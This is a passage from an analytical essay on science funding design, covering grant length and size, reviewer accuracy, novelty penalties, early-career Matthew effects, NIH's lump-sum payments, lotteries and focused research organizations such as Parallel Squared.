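where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the scientist cares about money relative to time. They estimated γ at 0.77, so a 1% increase in money is worth more than three times as much as a 1% increase in length. In this formula, a scientist accepts a longer grant if its amount is at least

A₁ × (D₁ / D₂)^((1−γ)/γ),

where A₁ and D₁ describe the shorter grant and D₂ is the new length. The average short grant paid about $780,000 over three and a half years, and professors would give up about $57,000 of it for one more year. They would accept $810,000 over ten years in place of $1 million over five.

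The researchers were comparing total amounts, so a longer grant gave them less money each year. HHMI's longer term adds years at the full yearly rate, which any scientist would prefer. The small sum they would give up for more time suggests that most do not feel seriously constrained by the length of a single grant, perhaps because they expect to win others.

In 2015, NIH's general medical sciences institute, NIGMS, tried this exchange with the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA), which offered more stability and flexibility for somewhat less money. Myers and Tham estimate that it lasted about 30% longer than earlier support and provided 10% to 20% less money in total. By their formula, the average professor would give up only about 8% of their funding for that much extra time. The flexibility also has value, which may be why some scientists welcomed the award, though others feared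 layoffs.

A grant's terms also affect who applies. Myers and Tham predicted that scientists who are cautious, need little money or find it hard to raise more would give up the most money for a longer grant, and their results fit that prediction. A funder that offers long, small grants to encourage boldness may therefore attract scientists who want security. Myers and Tham conclude that grant design probably matters more by changing who applies than by changing how winners work.

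### Freedom

The best-known figures on freedom come from Fast Grants, which the economist Tyler Cowen, the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu set up in April 2020 to fund COVID-19 research within days. They made more than 260 grants that year and later surveyed the recipients. In an essay published by the venture capital firm a16z (2021), the founders report that 78% of respondents said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints. 81% said their programmes would become more ambitious, 62% would work outside their usual field, and 44% would pursue more hypotheses that others think unlikely. The founders conclude that the funding system holds back "the world's smartest researchers".

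The survey can't support so strong a conclusion. Nature's news article *COVID ‘Fast Grants’ sped up pandemic science* (2021) gives the sample for this question as 81 recipients, all of whom had won a grant after moving quickly on an urgent problem, and says the question was about "unconstrained, permanent funding". If that was the wording, respondents were imagining lifelong security as well as freedom. They could apparently choose as many changes as they liked, whereas Myers and Tham's professors, who also had unrestricted money, could choose only two. Those professors chose bigger versions of existing projects almost twice as often as work in new directions.

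Myers (2020) found in *The Elasticity of Science* that NIH had to offer scientists a substantial amount of expected funding to shift them even slightly towards topics it chose, and he concluded that switching costs are large. Scientists might move more readily to a subject of their own choosing, but they would still have to learn it.

In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how far scientists' new work lay from their earlier work, using 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents, according to Nature Asia (2025). The further scientists moved, the harder they found it to publish, the fewer citations they received and the less likely their papers were to reach the top 5%. This "pivot penalty" appeared across fields, career stages, levels of productivity and kinds of funding. Franzoni and Veugelers add that it seems to have grown over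 time.

The penalty for moving to a distant subject is more than the ordinary risk of exploring. If distant moves were only riskier, they should have led to more great successes as well as more failures, but they also lowered a scientist's chance of writing a top 5% paper. Scientists who moved because their old subject had stopped producing results might have done poorly anyway. But COVID-19 drew many people into a new subject for a different reason, and the penalty held there as well. Papers on the pandemic were highly cited overall, but much less so when the scientists who wrote them came from distant fields.

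But the penalty applies to work that is new to the scientist, not necessarily to work that is new to everyone. Gene targeting was a radical idea, but Capecchi reached it through his own experiments on injected DNA, so a measure of this kind would probably not show that he had moved far. Franzoni and Veugelers cite a 2015 study of chemistry in which researchers who tested previously unexplored relationships were more likely both to fail and to have a high impact, as one would expect from ordinary risk. The HHMI investigators also produced more top papers while changing their subjects only modestly. Freedom to pursue an unproven idea within one's own expertise may therefore be worth much more than freedom to change fields.

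A low success rate on the first attempt is also compatible with exploring being worthwhile. In the earlier invented example, the known method succeeds in 55% of years, and one year's trial shows whether a new method will always work or never work. With p for the known method's chance of success and n for the number of years in the award, trying the new method pays if its chance of working is above

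p / (n − (n − 1)p).

Trying a new method breaks even when its first-year chance of success is 38% on a two-year award, 20% on a five-year award and 11% on a ten-year award. On a five-year award, a scientist could therefore accept a first-year chance almost two-thirds below the usual one and still come out ahead. The example favours exploring because it assumes that a method that works once keeps working. Applying this reasoning to real pivots would require knowing whether scientists recover in the years after a move. An anonymous reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), thought the paper had under-explored the benefits of pivoting and raised the timing of rewards as another possible explanation.

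### Size

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, studied all R01 applications from 1980 to 2000, both funded and unfunded. Winning a grant worth about $1.7 million led to one additional paper over the next five years, an increase of 7%. By contrast, the matched R01s in the Pioneer evaluation were credited with about one paper for every $150,000 in direct costs.

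The difference arises partly because scientists who win a grant would have published many of the same papers without it. Jacob and Lefgren suggest that scientists who lose an R01 often respond by finding other funding. Their estimate therefore compares scientists who won a particular grant with scientists who had partly replaced it, and it understates what a laboratory would lose if it had no funding. It also relies on applicants near NIH's funding line, who are less exceptional than HHMI investigators, and it would miss papers that students and staff paid by the grant wrote without the applicant.

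Counting the papers that acknowledge a grant has the opposite fault. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* points out that scientists often hold several grants, yet programme officers tend to credit output to their own award.

Jeremy Berg, then director of NIGMS, avoided that problem by counting all the papers published by scientists the institute funded. He found only a weak correlation (0.14) between their direct funding in fiscal 2006 and their papers from 2007 to 2010. Average output stopped rising and began to fall above about $600,000 to $750,000 a year. These were established biomedical researchers, and some of the best-funded may have done more expensive work.

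Both studies are evidence that output rises less than proportionally with funding, at least for papers in general. This favours many smaller grants only if the additional scientists are productive enough. Suppose a funder can double one scientist's money or give the same sum to a second scientist. If output rises with funding at elasticity e, doubling the money multiplies the first scientist's output by 2^e. Funding the second scientist yields more if they would produce more than 2^e − 1 times the first scientist's original output. With an elasticity of 0.3, that threshold is about 23%.

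The same calculation is less favourable to small grants when the aim is breakthroughs, because the best scientists are further ahead in top papers. Before the HHMI appointments, the controls had 44% as many top 1% papers as the investigators. If that gap reflected ability, a funder would get more top papers by doubling an investigator's money than by funding a control whenever the elasticity for top papers was above about 0.5. Neither Jacob and Lefgren nor Berg estimated that elasticity for scientists of this standard.

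Myers and Tham's survey suggests one reason why returns might fall as grants grow. Professors with larger hypothetical grants would spend a greater share on their own salary and training and a smaller share on other people's salaries. Myers and Tham think students and staff may be the people who help a laboratory explore new directions.

### The trade-off within a fixed budget

A funder with a steady yearly budget B, paying each scientist a yearly amount a for a term of D years, can make n new awards a year, where

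B = n × a × D.

The table assumes a budget of $100 million a year.

| Yearly amount | Term | New awards a year | Scientists funded at once | Cost of one award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5 years | 20 | 100 | $5 million |
| $1 million | 10 years | 10 | 100 | $10 million |
| $500,000 | 10 years | 20 | 200 | $5 million |
| $500,000 | 5 years | 40 | 200 | $2.5 million |

If a funder doubles the length of its awards and keeps the yearly amount the same, it can make only half as many new awards each year, though it supports the same number of scientists at any one time. If 100 people apply each year, their chance of success falls from 20% to 10%, and the funder pays twice as much for each poor choice. To keep making 20 awards a year, it would have to halve what each laboratory receives per year. Each award would still total $5 million, and Myers and Tham's formula implies that the average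 professor would prefer to receive the same total over ten years rather than five, though they estimated it on grants of at most $2 million.

The funder would also need to phase in the change. If it made every new award a ten-year one from the start, it would make 20 awards a year for five years and then none for the next five, because no awards would expire in that time. It could avoid this by making half of the first five years' awards for five years and half for ten, which would leave it 10 awards to make every year afterwards.

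### NIH's up-front payments

NIH normally pays multi-year grants in annual installments, each from that year's budget. In mid-2025 the government began requiring it to pay some of them in a lump sum. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, the rule covered half of the awards remaining in that fiscal year.

Paying grants as lump sums temporarily reduces the number of new grants a funder can make, even though it does not lengthen them. Suppose the funder in the table, with 100 scientists on five-year awards, switches entirely to lump sums. In the first year, 80 continuing awards cost $80 million, and the other $20 million pays for four complete awards instead of the first year of 20 awards. The number of new awards then rises to eight, 12 and 16, and returns to 20 in the fifth year, when no old instalments are left. Over the first four years, the funder makes 40 fewer awards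 than it would have without the switch.

AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*, a notice from an association of nursing leaders, reports that the number of scientists winning R01s fell 24%, from 7,720 in fiscal 2024 to 5,885 in 2025. The success rate fell from 26% to 19% for early-career applicants and from 27% to 20% for established ones. An increase in applicants explains part of the fall, but NIH's leaders acknowledged that the lump-sum policy had probably contributed. The Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. It found that NIH made fewer awards in fiscal 2025 than its average for the previous three years but spent more on them, which is consistent with paying for future years in advance.

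Award numbers have only partly recovered. *Tracking NIH Awards in FY 2026 (Oct. 1-June 30)* (2026), from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), counts 6,224 new and competing awards in those nine months. That is more than a year earlier but 22% below the same point in fiscal 2024, and R01s were down 18%. By mid-May, NIH had paid $402 million up front for 601 research project grants, according to AAMC's *Multiyear Funding of NIH Research Grants* (2026). That averages about $670,000 each, less than a typical R01 costs over its full term, so many of these grants were probably small or short. Congress limited up-front funding for fiscal 2026, using NIH's 2025 commitments as the reference point, according to AAMC's guidance to universities.

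Scientists who receive a lump sum may gain stability and flexibility, though they still have to report progress every year. Those who miss out face harder competition. Joshua Jacobs, a biomedical engineer at Columbia University, told The Transmitter that his proposal scored 7% (lower is better) and would surely have won funding in earlier years. He did not know whether to close existing projects or put more effort into new applications. If rejection pushes scientists towards safer topics, as it did the ERC's early-career applicants, the policy could give the winners more security but make the larger number of losing applicants more cautious.

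## Choosing whom to fund

Each choice matters more when a funder makes fewer awards, and most in person-based funding, where the funder can't correct a poor choice by turning down the next proposal. HHMI promised each investigator it appointed in 2021 roughly $9 million over seven years, whereas a five-year R01 at the 2007 average provides just over $1 million in direct costs.

### How funders look for people

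HHMI's jury screens nominees for an independent "big hit", a high-impact paper written without a former mentor, before studying their plans and interviewing them. The jury looks for independence because a young scientist's best paper often depends heavily on the supervisor's ideas and equipment. The screen saves time, but it limits the award to people who have already had one success.

Warren Weaver, a mathematician who directed the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences programme from 1932 to 1955, relied less on formal applications. He visited laboratories, asked scientists about one another and kept private notes on the people he met. A funder who works this way can back scientists before they make a breakthrough. But the choice depends on one person's taste and contacts, applicants can't answer criticisms they never see, and a scientist nobody mentions is unlikely to get a visit.

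### What reviewers can predict

The largest test of expert judgement is a 2015 study by Danielle Li and Leila Agha of 137,215 R01 project grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. NIH ranks applications by percentile, with 0 as the best. Li and Agha compared grants that the same panel had judged in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, career stage and university. A score about ten points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer top 1% papers. So the reviewers knew something that the applicants' records didn't show. But R01 reviewers score both the scientist and the proposed research, so the study can't show which of the two they judged well.

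Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much gloomier conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within that range, scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations. If NIH could fund only half of the 102,740 grants and chose by score, a grant that would end up in the more cited half would have a 58% chance of funding, compared with 50% in a lottery.

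Both readings are right, because a score can be useless for predicting one grant and still useful for choosing thousands. In Fang and colleagues' analysis, each percentile point of improvement in score was associated with about 9.6 more citations. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 20, the better half would average ten points ahead of the worse half, or 96 more citations per grant. Funding the better half would then yield 48 more citations per grant than choosing at random, about a sixth of the 291 that the average R01 in the full data earned. But citations varied so widely between grants (the standard deviation was about 600) that a difference of 96 is almost no help in predicting how any one grant will do. Part of the 9.6 may be spurious, because papers came to attract more citations over the same decades in which NIH grew more selective. Recent grants therefore tend to have both better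 scores and more citations.

Reviewers' scores predicted results best at the very top of the range. Li and Agha estimated that grants scored near 0, the best score, produced 0.05 more papers in the most cited 0.1% than grants scored near 10. The average grant produced 0.05 such papers. Fang and colleagues found that grants scored 2 or better stood out, while those scored from 3 to 20 hardly differed. Reviewers can therefore recognise some future breakthroughs, at least as measured by citations. Neither analysis covers the applications that NIH rejected, so neither can show how many breakthroughs it missed.

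### The penalty for novelty

Panels that can identify future hits may still give unusual work lower ratings. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, describe an experiment at Harvard Medical School in which Boudreau and colleagues found that proposals with more new combinations of keywords got worse ratings. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan themselves examine whether the European Research Council (ERC), which set out in 2007 to fund "high risk/high gain" research, chose people with a record of novel work.

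They examined 8,688 applications from 2007 to 2013. They counted a paper as highly novel if it ranked in the top 1% of its field for citing journals that no earlier paper had cited together, with more weight on journals from distant subjects. About 14% of applicants had published such a paper in the previous five years, and 27% had published a top 1% paper by citations. Applicants with highly novel papers succeeded about as often as everyone else. But they were more likely to have highly cited papers, which panels strongly favoured, and when the economists controlled for this, applicants with highly novel papers were less likely to succeed.

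Their estimates don't translate directly into success rates, so the table starts from an assumed 10% chance for an applicant with neither kind of paper, which is close to the ERC's overall rate. The other rates are calculated from their coefficients.

| Papers in the five years before applying | Chance of a grant |
|---|---|
| Neither highly novel nor highly cited | 10% (assumed) |
| Highly novel only | 7% |
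| Highly cited only | 20% |
| Both | 15% |

Having also done unusual work thus cut a highly cited scientist's chance of funding by about a quarter. For these applicants the penalty came in the first stage, when each panel sorted 100 to 200 short proposals and probably relied on the applicants' records. It disappeared in the second stage, when panels and outside experts read the full proposals. Applicants with a novel paper but no highly cited one were instead penalized mainly in the second stage. Close reading seems to have helped unusual scientists only if they already had a highly cited paper. Scientists of this kind are the ones who pass HHMI's screen.

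The penalty was larger for early-career applicants. The published version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025), adds that it was also larger for applicants outside the top host institutions. *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (2021) reports a similar pattern in a leading Swiss programme, where scientists who did novel research applied more often than others but received lower ratings and fewer grants.

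Maria Leptin, the ERC's president, replied in Science|Business that the measure captures only one kind of novelty and that the economists had not seen the proposals or the panels' comments. Both points are fair, and the economists make them too. She suggested that much of the penalty falls on work that spans two fields, which the ERC already knew was slightly less likely to be funded. She also accepted that judging projects on feasibility had worked against risky ideas, and said the ERC had removed that criterion from the first step of evaluation.

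Letting one officer decide, as the Rockefeller Foundation did with Weaver, might avoid the caution of panels. NIH officers sometimes fund an application that reviewers scored badly. In Li and Agha's data, the roughly 1% of R01s with scores worse than 50 did better than their scores predicted. The US National Science Foundation went further and let officers in a programme for risky research choose projects without outside review. According to Veugelers and colleagues, a 2013 evaluation found that the officers routinely spent only a small part of the money available, although some projects had transformative results.

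### How one success leads to the next

A funder that judges people by their record assumes that the record reflects ability. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, tested how much of the record reflects earlier luck. The Dutch research council awards €250,000 grants to all recent PhD graduates who apply and score above a cutoff, so the researchers could compare applicants just above it with those just below.

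| | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Later applied for the council's mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won one | 10% | 26% |
| Won, among those who applied (calculated) | 25% | 44% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

After eight years the narrow winners had collected about €180,000 more than the narrow losers from Dutch and European grants, not counting the first grant. They had not published more papers or earned more citations, so better results don't explain the extra funding. Reviewers may have treated the first grant as a mark of quality, or the grant may have given winners time to write stronger applications.

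Part of the gap arose because some losers stopped applying. If losers had applied for a mid-career grant at the same rate as winners, and had succeeded as often as the losers who did apply, about 15% would have won one instead of 10%, closing roughly a third of the gap. This assumes that the losers who gave up were as strong as those who carried on.

A larger study suggests that the Dutch result is at the high end. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* covers more than 109,000 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Among all applicants, 26% of early winners later won another grant, against 15% of early losers. Among applicants close to the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%, a gap that could be due to chance. A statistical model fitted to all the applicants showed a moderate advantage for early winners, who were more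 likely to apply again. After five years, an estimated 36% of winners had reapplied, against 29% of losers of the same estimated quality. Winners did not get higher scores from reviewers when they did apply. The model has to infer quality from review scores and citations, and the study is an *eLife* preprint that has not been revised since the reviewers commented.

FNR, Luxembourg's research fund, took part in this study and reports the same pattern in its 1,263 applications, again with no sign that reviewers favoured previous winners. It has started giving merit certificates to applicants whose proposals deserved funding but missed out because the budget was too small. Bol and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, which is to tell rejected applicants how close they came. Either might help if the main problem is that rejected applicants give up, but neither has been tested in a trial.

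The multi-funder study also tested whether narrowly missing a grant improves scientists' later work. In 2019 Wang and colleagues found that scientists who narrowly lost an early grant and later reapplied went on to write more highly cited papers than the narrow winners, suggesting that the setback might have made them stronger. The new study found the same gap among applicants near the funding line, but its researchers think it comes from who reapplies. For example, 100 winners and 100 losers could be identical, with half of each group strong (three highly cited papers each) and half weak (one each). If all the winners reapply, they average two. If only 40 strong losers and 10 weak ones reapply, those losers average 2.6, although losing improved nobody's work. Consistent with this explanation, the gap disappeared when the researchers counted all the losers near the line, including those who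 didn't reapply. FNR found no setback effect in its own programmes.

*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* also found that winners of UK awards later raised more money but did not, overall, produce better papers. So when funders choose people, part of what looks like a strong record is a history of earlier awards. HHMI's jury adds to this effect when it treats an NIH grant as a sign that a nominee can run a laboratory.

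### When reviewers judge the scientist

In 2014 the Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR), the federal funder of medical research, split its open competition into two programmes. The Foundation Grants judged mainly the scientist and paid for up to seven years, while the other programme judged mainly the proposed project. In a 2019 *Lancet* study, Holly Witteman and colleagues compared men's and women's success over five years. According to *The status of academic interventional radiologists in Germany*, the study found that women did significantly worse than men when reviewers focused on the scientist, but not when they focused on the science. *Gender inequities in medical research funding is driving an exodus of women* puts the gap in the programme that judged the research at only 0.9%.

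The comparison is useful because one agency ran both programmes at the same time. But CIHR did not assign applicants to them randomly, so the women who applied for Foundation Grants may have differed from the men in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The result also has two possible causes. Reviewers may have undervalued women whose records were as good as men's, or they may have accurately judged records that earlier disadvantage had weakened. The Dutch results suggest that failing to win an early grant could weaken anyone's later record in this way.

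Older Canadian figures show a similar pattern. *Gender differences in grant and personnel award funding rates* found that, over 15 years of CIHR's previous system, women's success rate was 11% below men's for research grants but 25% below for personnel awards, which support a scientist rather than a project.

But judging people doesn't always work against women. In the 1990s HHMI was more likely to appoint women than men with similar records. Nintil suggests three explanations: the women were better than their records showed, bias elsewhere had left more talented women for HHMI to find, or HHMI deliberately favoured them. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) looked at over 70,000 applications to eight funders and found no clear overall gap between men's and women's success rates, though women made up only 36% of applicants. The Canadian result is best read as a warning about one way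 of judging people, in which reviewers rely heavily on track records.

CIHR has since ended the Foundation Grants. *Strategies to Prevent or Reduce Gender Bias in Peer Review* notes that, as early as a 2015 pilot round, women in the middle and later stages of their careers were less likely than men to win. That is a good reason to change how a programme picks people, but it isn't evidence against seven-year awards. Ricón found no analysis of whether the grants had produced better science, so Canada seems to have learned much more from this large trial of person-based funding about who won than about what they did with the money.

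### The scientist nobody would have picked

Stuart Buck, who runs the Good Science Project, argues in *The Karikó problem* (2022) that person-based funding has a blind spot. His example is Katalin Karikó, a Hungarian biochemist who spent decades trying to turn messenger RNA into medicine. She took her PhD at the University of Szeged, moved to the United States in 1985 and became a research assistant professor at the University of Pennsylvania, off the tenure track. NIH rejected every application she made for this work, and in 1995 the university demoted her.

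She stayed, and a couple of years later she got talking to Drew Weissman, an immunologist, at the office copier, and he invited her to work in his laboratory. Together they found a way to modify messenger RNA so that the immune system would not destroy it. *Nature* rejected their paper as an "incremental contribution" before another journal published it in 2005. Their discovery became the basis of two Covid-19 vaccines, and they shared the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine.

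Karikó's project applications were rejected, so her story is not evidence in favor of the R01. None of those applications appears in Li and Agha's data. But a funder looking for proven people would have passed over her too. When her university demoted her, she had no big hit of her own and no famous mentor, and HHMI then relied on universities to nominate candidates. Capecchi, by contrast, had a laboratory, an NIH grant and two safe projects to draw on when his panel rejected gene targeting.

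One famous case can't show how common such people are, because those who gave up, and the many whose unpopular ideas were wrong, aren't remembered for any discovery. Weaver's method might have done better, since someone like Weissman could have told him about her, but only if he had happened to ask.

### Making fewer mistakes

Buck proposes funding a much wider range of people and ideas, including unpopular ones. He thinks backing 10,000 people like the young Karikó would be worthwhile even if only one of them produced something as important as her work. At the 2007 cost of an R01, supporting 10,000 scientists for five years would cost about $11 billion, or $2.25 billion a year, which is about 5% of the nearly $43 billion that NIH spent on research in 2021. The plan is affordable, but it should be judged against what the same money would have produced in ordinary grants, and nobody knows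 how much the people whom panels now reject would produce. Buck has since added that there may be ways to spot brilliance and persistence early.

The evidence on grant size somewhat supports spreading money more widely. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied university researchers in three disciplines funded by Canada's science and engineering council. Larger grants were only weakly associated with more papers, citations and highly cited papers, and the gains shrank as grants grew. If the council gave more money to better scientists, the true effect of money was probably weaker still. *Patterns of Research Funding Across Research Subjects* (2026) reviews similar work and concludes that smaller grants for more researchers may raise total output. The Canadian council's Discovery programme already funds long-term research programmes instead of short, defined projects,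 so a funder can give scientists freedom without making awards large or rare. Spreading money early would also keep more people applying, and much of the winners' advantage seems to arise because unsuccessful applicants apply less often. But it would leave less money for the few exceptional scientists, and reviewers have shorter records by which to judge younger scientists.

Fang and colleagues propose a lottery. Reviewers would identify the best 20% of applications, and NIH would choose among these at random or according to its own priorities. The researchers note that New Zealand's Health Research Council already selects some proposals this way, for its Explorer Grants. A lottery would save reviewers from ranking applications they can barely tell apart, and it would keep the funder from treating small differences in scores as differences in merit. It would also give the funder the random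 comparison that the HHMI study lacked.

On the figures above, a pure lottery among the top 20% would lose about a sixth of the citations, and perhaps a larger share of the breakthroughs, because reviewers' scores are most informative at the very top. NIH could avoid much of that loss by funding applications with scores of 2 or better outright and holding a lottery for the rest of the top 20%. A lottery would do little for someone like Karikó, though, since she would have had to reach the top 20% to enter.

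A country can also keep both kinds of award, since they tend to miss different people. Canadian reviewers put women at a disadvantage when they judged the scientist, while panels that judge projects have turned down ideas like gene targeting. Suppose each of two funders has a 20% chance of backing a good but unpopular idea. The chance that at least one backs it is 36% (1 − 0.8²) if they judge independently, but only 20% if they always agree. The second funder adds less when it uses the same reviewers as the first or counts the first one's grants in an applicant's favour.

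## Focused research organizations

An R01 and an HHMI award both go to a scientist who runs a laboratory, usually one that relies on students and postdocs. Some work doesn't suit such a laboratory, however well the funder chooses its head. Focused research organizations (FROs) are non-profit teams with a fixed lifespan that try to do this work and build things for other scientists to use.

### Work that neither universities nor companies take on

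Convergent Research, the non-profit that launched the first FROs, gives the Hubble Space Telescope and the Large Hadron Collider in *About Focused Research Organizations* as examples of projects too big for one university group and not profitable enough for a start-up. Most such projects are smaller. In *Focused Research Organizations*, Wu (2023) attributes the gap to incentives. Universities give little credit for teamwork across disciplines or for work unlikely to lead to papers, and companies can't profit from something they give away. A university laboratory also struggles to hire engineers at industry wages.

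Suppose a new measuring method would cost $25 million to develop and would save 1,000 laboratories $50,000 each, for a total of $50 million. A company that could sell it to only 300 of them would take in at most $15 million, and a laboratory with one R01 grant of average size for 2007 would need 111 years of grant money to develop it.

The idea for FROs came from conversations in Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT, mostly among researchers trying to map the brain, according to MIT Media Lab's *Former MIT researchers advance a new model for innovation*. Two of them, Sam Rodriques and Adam Marblestone, published it in 2020 as a proposal for the Day One Project, which collects policy ideas for the US government. MIT reports that their writing attracted philanthropic money, which Marblestone, Tom Kalil and Anastasia Gamick used to start Convergent. In 2021 it helped launch E11 Bio, which builds tools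 for tracing how the brain is wired, and Cultivarium, which makes more kinds of microorganism usable in synthetic biology. Convergent has since raised almost $400 million from more than 30 funders, according to Convergent Research's *Get involved*.

### How an FRO starts, runs and ends

Convergent begins by looking for bottlenecks, obstacles that hold up a whole field. Its staff consult leading scientists, run workshops and take proposals from anyone. Convergent Research's *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA as an Activation Partner* (2025) gives a rough guess of about 100 bottlenecks, a few in each of 20 basic fields.

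Convergent's staff discuss short proposals with experts and then ask whether any donor in their network is interested. Convergent doesn't fund FROs itself, so a proposal that appeals to no donor goes no further, even if the problem is important. If a donor is interested, the founders write a detailed plan with numerical milestones and explain how researchers would use the result. Convergent has also rejected three or four ideas because of the harm they might do.

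Meridial, one of the first two British FROs that Convergent helped to launch, is a good example of how FROs find their founders. Convergent and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of risky research, held an open call that drew more than 90 proposals within weeks (Shah, *One year of Activation Partners*, 2026). Selected teams spent six months in a residency where people who had built FROs helped them turn an idea into a multi-year plan and pitch it for funding (Convergent Research, *Call for Focused Research Organizations (FROs) in the UK*). ARIA then backed two teams. Mehmet Fisek's team, Meridial, is building a microscopy platform to follow the connections between brain cells in living animals over time, because neuroscientists have mostly had to work from static snapshots. Meridial received £14 million, and Echo Labs, which wants to measure and forecast the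 condition of ecosystems, received £7 million, according to ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026). A Convergent Research press release (2026) calls both awards "initial", so the final budgets may be larger.

An FRO usually has 10 to 30 full-time staff and lasts about five years. Wu reports that in 2023 Convergent had $50 million in commitments from donors for two new FROs, or about $25 million each. For a team of 20 over five years, that is $250,000 per person per year, including equipment. That $25 million would cover the direct costs of about 22 five-year R01s at the 2007 average, or nearly three of the seven-year HHMI appointments made in 2021.

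While the FRO runs, Convergent manages its milestones and governance centrally. Donors who add $1 million or more to a main donor's gift can make their money conditional on adequate progress. In the FRO's later years, the team tries to get its results into use. It may publish data and software, supply materials to laboratories, hand the technology to a larger institution, license it or start a company. Convergent says academics and non-profits can still use anything the FRO sells for research free of charge. The first two FROs would reach the end of a five-year term around 2026, so little is known yet about what happens afterwards.

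### A fixed goal and a free choice of method

An FRO is almost a pure case of project-based funding because it has a fixed goal. Convergent Research's rules let a team change its strategy but not its goals. Convergent also lists hiring 20 excellent researchers to follow their own ideas in one building as a common mistake in proposals. That approach is closer to how the Arc Institute, a research institute in California, supports its scientists.

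However, the team has more freedom in how it pursues the goal than the project description of an R01 formally allows. It can drop a method that fails, provided some other method could reach the same goal. In the earlier invented example, this ability to switch made exploring worthwhile. Funders also look closely at the founders themselves, since the founders must hire and lead a team full time.

FROs lack other terms that encourage exploration in Manso's model. The funder doesn't promise to continue after five years, so the reward for a late success has to come from elsewhere. Convergent Research expects staff to leave as the leading experts in a field they helped to create, which is plausible if the project succeeds but doesn't help them if it fails. Conditional donations also resemble the threat of early termination that removed most of the benefit of late rewards in the lemonade stand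 experiment. That threat does less harm in engineering than in slow work like gene targeting, because an engineering team can often show within a year or two that a component works.

### Parallel Squared and the 27-fold claim

Parallel Squared Technology Institute, established in 2023 in Watertown, Massachusetts, is an FRO that works on measuring the proteins in single cells. Cells differ so much that biologists would like to study thousands in each experiment, and the institute aims to study thousands in parallel, according to Convergent Research's *Parallel Squared Technology Institute*. Existing technology handles only about a dozen cells at once. It also costs $2 to $50 per cell, according to Asimov Press' *How to Scale Proteomics*, so 10,000 cells cost between $20,000 and $500,000.

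Researchers measure proteins by cutting them into fragments and weighing the fragments in a mass spectrometer. They can process several samples together by attaching a tag of slightly different weight to each sample's fragments, which lets software tell the samples apart. *Increasing the throughput of sensitive proteomics by plexDIA* (2022) reported that using three tags tripled the number of protein ratios measured without losing accuracy or coverage. The paper came out before the Parallel Squared institute existed. According to the Slavov Laboratory's *Single-cell proteomics*, the institute grew out of technologies and alumni from that laboratory at Northeastern University and set out to scale up the methods.

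In *Strategies for Increasing the Depth and Throughput of Protein Analysis by plexDIA*, Derks and Slavov (2023) argued that better tags and data collection could increase the gain substantially. They listed both the university and the institute as their employers. The institute has since worked on several parts of the problem. The preprint *PSMtags improve peptide sequencing and throughput in sensitive proteomics*, by Specht, Yeh and colleagues, presents new tags. bioRxiv's *Parallel Squared Technology Institute* channel lists among its preprints JMod, a 2025 method for interpreting the overlapping signals. In November 2025, posts shared by Parallel Squared Technology Institute (2025) announced timePlex, which separates samples by time as well as weight, so the two gains multiply.

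The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* credits FROs with cutting the cost of proteomics 27-fold but gives no baseline. The published work is mainly about throughput, the number of samples a machine can process in a given time. The 27-fold figure may come from multiplying nine tags by three time slots, which would put 27 samples in one run.

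A 27-fold gain in throughput would cut the cost per sample by the same factor only if machine time were the whole cost. Suppose a sample costs $10, of which $8 is machine time and $2 is preparation. Dividing the $8 by 27 lowers the total to about $2.30, a little over a fourfold reduction. The threefold gain from three tags also predates the FRO, so the institute's own contribution to throughput would be about ninefold. That would still be a very good result for a few years' work, but a funder would need a published cost breakdown before relying on the claim about cost.

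Other researchers may also have achieved part of the gain without an FRO. The 2025 paper *SynchroSep-MS* describes feeding two samples into one machine with a short delay between them, which nearly doubles the information from a run. If that work did not build on Parallel Squared's, an ordinary laboratory could have developed the idea of separating samples by time.

### Two other cases and the missing failures

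[C]Worthy builds open-source tools for ocean-based carbon removal, according to Convergent Research's *Ecosystem*. One technique adds alkaline material to seawater so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide, and the Federation of American Scientists lists a global atlas of this technique among the achievements of FROs. The problem seems well suited to an FRO, because a company that sells carbon removal has a reason to overstate its effect, and a university laboratory would get little credit for maintaining the software after the first paper. The atlas's value depends mainly on whether regulators and buyers use it, and the Federation doesn't give figures for its use.

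The Lean FRO develops Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. Lean is older than the FRO, just as the tagging method is older than Parallel Squared, so counting Lean's users or the theorems they have checked would credit the FRO with much that it didn't do. A more useful measure would be how much faster the software improved and spread once it had a full-time team.

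There is no known published account of a failed FRO. Convergent Research described all seven of its running FROs as successful when it announced its partnership with ARIA, although none had yet completed five years. HHMI, by comparison, dropped some of its proven scientists after their first term. Even if all seven FROs were successful, that is too few to show that failure is rare. If 35% of FROs failed, seven out of seven would still succeed about one time in 20. The Good Science Project, writing about the US government's plans for such organizations, argues that anyone who funds ambitious science must become more comfortable publicly admitting what didn't work, and that this is difficult even at DARPA, the US defence research agency.

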